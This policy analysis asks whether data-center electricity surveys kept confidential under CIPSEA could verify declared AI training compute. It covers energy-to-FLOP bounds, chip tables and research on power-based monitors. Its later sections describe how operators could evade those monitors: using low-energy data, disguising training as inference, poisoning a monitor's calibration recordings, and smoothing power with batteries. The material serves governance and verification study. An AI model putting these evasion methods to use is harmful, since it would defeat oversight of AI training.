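- **Vagueness:** the share of questions left blank, and how widely the reported figures scattered around the utility's.
- **Misstatement:** the average error, (reported − metered) / metered, with its sign.

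The sign of the errors helps to separate carelessness from lying. If the utility's records show 400,000 megawatt-hours at each of two sites, and their operators report 380,000 and 420,000, the errors are −5 and +5 percent and average zero. If both report 380,000, the average error is −5 percent. A consistent shortfall only among the warned companies would be good evidence that the warning had led them to understate their use.

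With 1,400 sites, EIA could detect only fairly large effects on refusal. If n sites in each group received the form and a share p refused, the smallest difference that EIA could expect to detect, by the usual statistical standards, would be about

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

With 700 sites in each group and a refusal rate of 10 percent, the smallest difference the study could detect is 4.5 percentage points. EIA would also have to assign whole companies to a group rather than individual sites, because otherwise one legal department might receive both versions. If the sites belonged to 300 companies, and each company answered for all of its sites or none, the smallest detectable difference would rise to almost 10 points. The study could therefore rule out a large drop in response but not a modest one.

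Companies randomly chosen to have their answers exposed to enforcement would have a fair complaint, so EIA might prefer to start with its old records. After CIPSEA became law in 2002, EIA moved some existing surveys under the new confidentiality pledge. If it still has the individual forms, it could check whether the same companies left fewer questions blank, or corrected their figures less often, once other agencies could no longer ask for their answers. This would cost little and would not expose any more answers to enforcement. However, other things also changed during that period, and oil and gas companies may not behave like data center operators.

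Neither study would reveal much about the few operators that host the largest training runs. If there were ten such companies, five in each group, a single dishonest answer could change the result. EIA would do better to compare each of these companies' answers with meter records, including readings from on-site generators, and ask the company to explain any differences.

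## Could facility energy data check a compute declaration?

Accurate survey answers would help an enforcement agency, and confidentiality law would hinder it, only if a site's electricity use indicated something about the computation done there. Annual electricity use does limit how much computation a site could have done, but the limit is so high that most understated declarations would fall below it.

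### From electricity to computation

Suppose a site uses E joules in a year. Dividing E by the site's PUE gives the energy that reached the IT equipment. Dividing again by P, the watts that each AI chip draws together with its share of the server, gives the total chip time, in seconds, that this energy could power. Each chip has a peak speed of R FLOP per second but achieves only a fraction of it, u, because it spends time waiting for data and for other chips. The computation C is therefore

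C = E × R × u / (P × PUE)

Take a site that uses 700 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year, which is 2.52 × 10^15 joules. Its chips have a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, achieve 40 percent of it and draw 1,200 watts each, and its PUE is 1.2. That much energy could run about 55,000 chips all year:

C = (2.52 × 10^15 × 10^15 × 0.4) / (1,200 × 1.2) = 7 × 10^26 FLOP

This is seven times California's threshold. The formula gives a maximum because it assumes AI chips used all of the site's IT electricity, but that maximum is firm only if the official uses the highest plausible values of R and u and the lowest plausible values of P and PUE.

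PUE makes the least difference. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates the size of AI data centers, Google's sites averaged a PUE of 1.09 in 2025, while an industry survey found an average of 1.44 for data centers of 30 megawatts or more. Replacing one figure with the other changes C by about a third. PUE also gives no information about u because, as Maksimov points out, it measures the efficiency of a site's cooling and power systems, not how well the IT equipment uses its electricity.

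Utilisation, u, matters more, and it can't be worked out from an electricity bill because a chip waiting for data still draws power. If u could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, the 700 GWh site could have done between 3.5 × 10^26 and 1.05 × 10^27 FLOP. The physical limit is higher than 0.6. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, reached 79 percent of an Nvidia A100 chip's published peak on simple matrix multiplication, though real training is less efficient.

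The type of chip matters most. Nvidia launched its Rubin chip in January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a product page from the cloud vendor CUDO Compute, lists a rack of 72 Rubin chips at about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, the format that Epoch AI believes most frontier training uses. The rack draws about 190 kilowatts in its lower-power configuration. Per chip, that is 2.5 × 10^16 FLOP per second and 2,640 watts, or about 3,000 watts after adding the 14 percent that Epoch AI allows for other IT equipment. CUDO Compute published the rack figures before the chip was available and warned that they might change.

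The table shows the most computation that 700 GWh could support at a PUE of 1.2.

| Utilisation (u) | Older chip (10^15 FLOP per second, 1,200 watts) | Rubin (2.5 × 10^16 FLOP per second, 3,000 watts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^27 |
| 0.4 | 7 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^27 |
| 0.6 | 1.05 × 10^27 | 1.05 × 10^28 |

Part of the tenfold difference comes from the number format, because the older chip's figure is typical of 16-bit arithmetic. A developer that trained in 4-bit arithmetic could widen the difference, since Tom's Hardware gives Rubin's 4-bit training speed as 3.5 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

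More efficient chips also make a fixed threshold harder to police with energy data. At 40 percent utilisation, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 100 GWh on the older chips but only 10 GWh on Rubin. A site full of Rubin chips with 1 megawatt of IT capacity, the smallest size EIA proposes to survey, could just about complete such a run in a year.

### What an annual total could expose

An official could be confident that a declaration was wrong if the declared computation needed more energy than the site used. Suppose a developer declares that it performed 10^27 FLOP on the older chips at a site that used 400 GWh. The computation would have needed 1,000 GWh at 40 percent utilisation, and 500 GWh even at 80 percent.

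However, a developer trying to stay below a threshold would declare too little computation, not too much. The test is more likely to catch a developer that did part of a run at a site it hadn't reported, or that inflated the figure for a declared model to account for work on a secret model.

The official could use the same calculation to clear a company. If all of a developer's sites together used 40 GWh and had only the older chips, they could not have performed more than 8 × 10^25 FLOP, even at 80 percent utilisation. The official could accept that no model had passed 10^26 FLOP that year, as long as she was sure she had counted every site.

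An annual total is more useful for checking a declaration of hardware. If an operator declares 10,000 of the older chips at a site, those chips and their cooling could use at most 126 GWh a year. If the site used 400 GWh, something else used at least 274 GWh. It might be ordinary servers or undeclared AI chips, and an inspector could find out by visiting.

### Why most understatements would go unnoticed

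The company in the earlier example declared 8 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was twice that. On the older chips at 40 percent utilisation, the declared run would have taken 80 GWh and the real one 160 GWh. If the site used 400 GWh that year, either figure would be consistent with the total. On Rubin chips, the two runs would have taken 8 and 16 GWh, a difference of 2 percent of the site's annual electricity use.

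Even if the site had used 160 GWh and only trained this one model, the company could say that its chips had run at 20 percent utilisation instead of 40. At 20 percent, an honestly declared run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP would also have taken 160 GWh. The official would need the company's training records to show otherwise.

Most large sites have more than one use. Epoch AI notes that companies may use the same AI data center to run experiments, train models and serve users. An operator whose site used 400 GWh could declare that training took 80 GWh when it really took 160 GWh, and the total on the survey form would be the same. In a colocation building, the total would also include electricity used by tenants unconnected to the developer.

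Developers can also spread a run over several sites. If the company trained its model at four sites, each would have used only 40 GWh on it, and the official would need all four forms and need to know that they belonged together. A run that lasted from November to February would also be split between two years' surveys.

On-site generation could mislead the official in the other direction. Suppose a site bought 400 GWh from its utility and generated another 300 GWh with its own gas turbines. If she counted only the purchases, her estimate of the maximum computation would be 43 percent too low, and she might accuse an honest company of declaring more computation than its electricity could support.

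### Hourly load, tenants and chip counts

Hourly data, which Senators Warren and Hawley requested in March, would let the official count only the electricity that a site used while the developer says it was training. A site that uses 400 GWh a year at a steady rate uses about 99 GWh in 90 days. With the older chips, it could have completed a run of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in that time only if utilisation was above 65 percent. The official would still rely on the developer for the dates, though a sudden rise or fall in the site's load might confirm them.

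Readings for each tenant would remove other companies' electricity from the calculation. If the developer used half of the site's power, the maximum would again fall by half.

Chip counts would help more than either, because the type of chip alone can change the answer tenfold. With them, the official could also calculate a second limit that doesn't depend on electricity, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, their utilisation and the length of the run. She would need a count for each type of chip, since large sites often mix them. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a profile of one data center in Nebraska, estimates that the site uses four types of Google's own AI chips.

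Congress could require all of this on a separate enforcement form, backed by the inspections described earlier.

### Hiding computation from an energy meter

More accurate energy measurements alone would not solve the problem. Kimpson and colleagues considered an inspector who has a perfect meter on a chip and has confirmed that the declared work ran in the declared number format. They asked how much extra work the operator could have done without the energy total looking wrong.

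The operator could cheat by changing how much energy each operation takes. On an A100, the researchers measured from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, a 25-fold range that depended mainly on the number format. Even within the 16-bit format, the energy per operation varied from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mostly because of the values the chip multiplied.

An operator could therefore run its declared work on data that takes little energy to process, let the inspector assume that the data took more, and use the difference for hidden work. This frees up to 1.09 picojoules for each declared operation. A hidden 8-bit operation can use as little as 0.51 picojoules, so the energy freed by each declared operation can power about two hidden ones. The operator can save a little more by reducing the chip's idle power.

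The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. From these limits, the researchers calculated that an operator could hide at most 1.16 times as much computation as the chip could perform in the declared format at full speed. This worst case occurs when the declared work takes up 42 percent of the chip's capacity.

Suppose the same ratio held for a cluster that could perform 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic over some period. If its operator declared 4.2 × 10^25, the energy total could not rule out another 1.16 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic. The researchers measured individual chips and left open how to do the calculation for a whole facility. Their figure is also a theoretical maximum that perhaps no operator could reach. In a test, they hid 41% of the chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest run.

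Extra checks would reduce the room for cheating, but they are demanding. The maximum would fall to 0.34 if the inspector re-ran the declared work on her own hardware and knew the chip's clock speed, but no reliable method for determining that speed is ready to use. It would fall to 0.059 if she could also assume that the hidden work resembled one of two language-model components the researchers had measured, and that the chip had never sat cold and idle. An official with a copy of Form EIA-872 could do none of this, and the energy figure would come from the operator itself.

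### Recognising training from its power pattern

Researchers have had more success identifying what kind of work a chip is doing by tracking how its power draw changes from moment to moment, rather than adding up its energy use.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 17 AI models and 25 other workloads in five-second stretches, at 10 million samples a second. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models it was not trained on.

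The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways. For three of the disguises, the classifier caught at least 99 percent of cases without having seen the disguise it was tested on. The hardest disguise to detect was training only a small add-on to a model and mixing this with ordinary inference. The classifier caught 48 to 88 percent of those cases, and at least 98 percent after the researchers added a check for a brief dip in power. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

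An earlier study by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari used the chip's own sensors, which need no extra equipment. Gargiulo and Kulp report that the method's accuracy averaged 98.2 percent but fell to 42.6 percent against the hardest disguise. The method's greater weakness is that the operator controls the software that handles the readings, so a dishonest operator could replay old ones.

A third approach comes closest to checking a declaration. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method in which the inspector first records the supply current of the operator's own chip during the declared work, then raises an alarm if the signal later departs from that recording. On one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained undeclared training, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. But if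 the operator secretly ran training during the first recording, which is used for calibration, the monitor could learn to accept it. Adding 18 windows of training to a calibration set of 340 completely hid one kind of run.

All three studies worked with individual chips. An inspector would more likely have one meter for a whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines that situation. When many chips train a model together, they compute, pause to exchange results and start again about once a second, so the site's power rises and falls in the same rhythm. In simulations, the researchers' method detected this rhythm in at least 96 percent of five-minute recordings when the operator wasn't hiding anything. It wrongly flagged 1 percent of recordings without a large training run. That would mean about three false alarms a day at an honest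 site, so the researchers also developed a test that combines many recordings.

An operator could hide training by varying the amount of work between pauses. The most effective version hid training in 73 percent of recordings, but the combined test still detected 87 percent of such runs within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent. In a small experiment, this method nearly doubled the computation needed to train a model equally well. Batteries could be a cheaper way to hide training, since a large enough battery between the chips and the meter would smooth out the rhythm, and some sites may install one anyway to protect the grid.

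The method needs at least two readings a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33 percent. An hourly reading combines about 3,600 of these cycles, and an annual total combines more than 30 million, so nobody could recover the rhythm from EIA's data. Even where the method works, it shows that someone is training a model but not how large the training run is.

### Estimates from satellites and permits

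An official who can't see the survey answers can still find out a good deal about large sites. Epoch AI publishes estimates based on satellite images, permits and company statements. Its analysts identify the cooling equipment outside a building, calculate how much heat it can remove and work out the IT power from that. They then estimate the number of chips from the types that the owner is likely to have bought:

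number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × allowance for servers and other IT equipment)

Epoch AI says 80 percent of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave a total power between 139 and 190 megawatts, and the analysts settled on 147. They made a larger error when they misidentified the cooling equipment at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, but they realized this was implausible for a building of its size.

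For Google Omaha, Epoch AI estimates 237 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equal to 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40 percent utilisation, the site could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a week, or about 2 percent of a year, so a run of that size could easily go unnoticed in an annual total. Epoch AI names Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks this as speculative. It often can't tell which company uses a site, or how much of the site that company uses.

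Satellite images show how much electricity a site could use, but not its actual consumption. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, therefore assumed that all 403 large sites they studied ran at 66.3 percent of capacity, which gave a total of 93.66 terawatt-hours for the year to April 2025. The assumption may be reasonable for a national total but could be badly wrong for one building. A site with 80 megawatts of capacity would use 465 gigawatt-hours a year at that rate, but could have used anything up to 700.

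Even at the national level, experts disagree about how heavily AI servers are used. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US data centers will use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030. Assuming that AI servers are busier and draw more power when idle raises the estimate to 782 terawatt-hours.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission recently approved a proposal requiring utilities to report to a register of large loads any customer that uses 50 megawatts or more, according to 商傳媒. An official with access to the register could use it to find sites, but not to learn what they compute.

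### How much the law withholds

For a site that the official already knows about, the main thing CIPSEA keeps from her is the measured electricity use. With that figure, she would not have to guess how full the site was, a guess that could be wrong by a third or more in the 80-megawatt example. But her estimate would still be uncertain by a factor of three because of utilisation and by up to a factor of ten because of the chips. If she suspected that a company had declared half of its true computation, the annual figure would almost never show whether she was right. If she had the legal power to demand records, she could get the same figure, in more detail, from the company or its utility.

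Confidentiality law is a bigger obstacle when an official doesn't yet know which sites to check. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a likely range of 30 to 79 percent, and says it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. EIA's survey would cover sites as small as 1 megawatt. As chips improve, more of these smaller sites will be able to train a model above 10^26 FLOP. If the law let the official read every survey form, she could list the sites that used enough electricity for such a run but whose operators had declared nothing. Most of them would probably be running ordinary online services, so she would have many false leads to check.

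This assessment would change if EIA kept the pilots' questions about servers and asked for the number and type of AI chips, which outsiders find hardest to estimate and which matter most in the formula. Strong evidence about a company's hardware would then be confidential under CIPSEA, although even a complete chip count would not show how much of the year the company had spent training a particular model.
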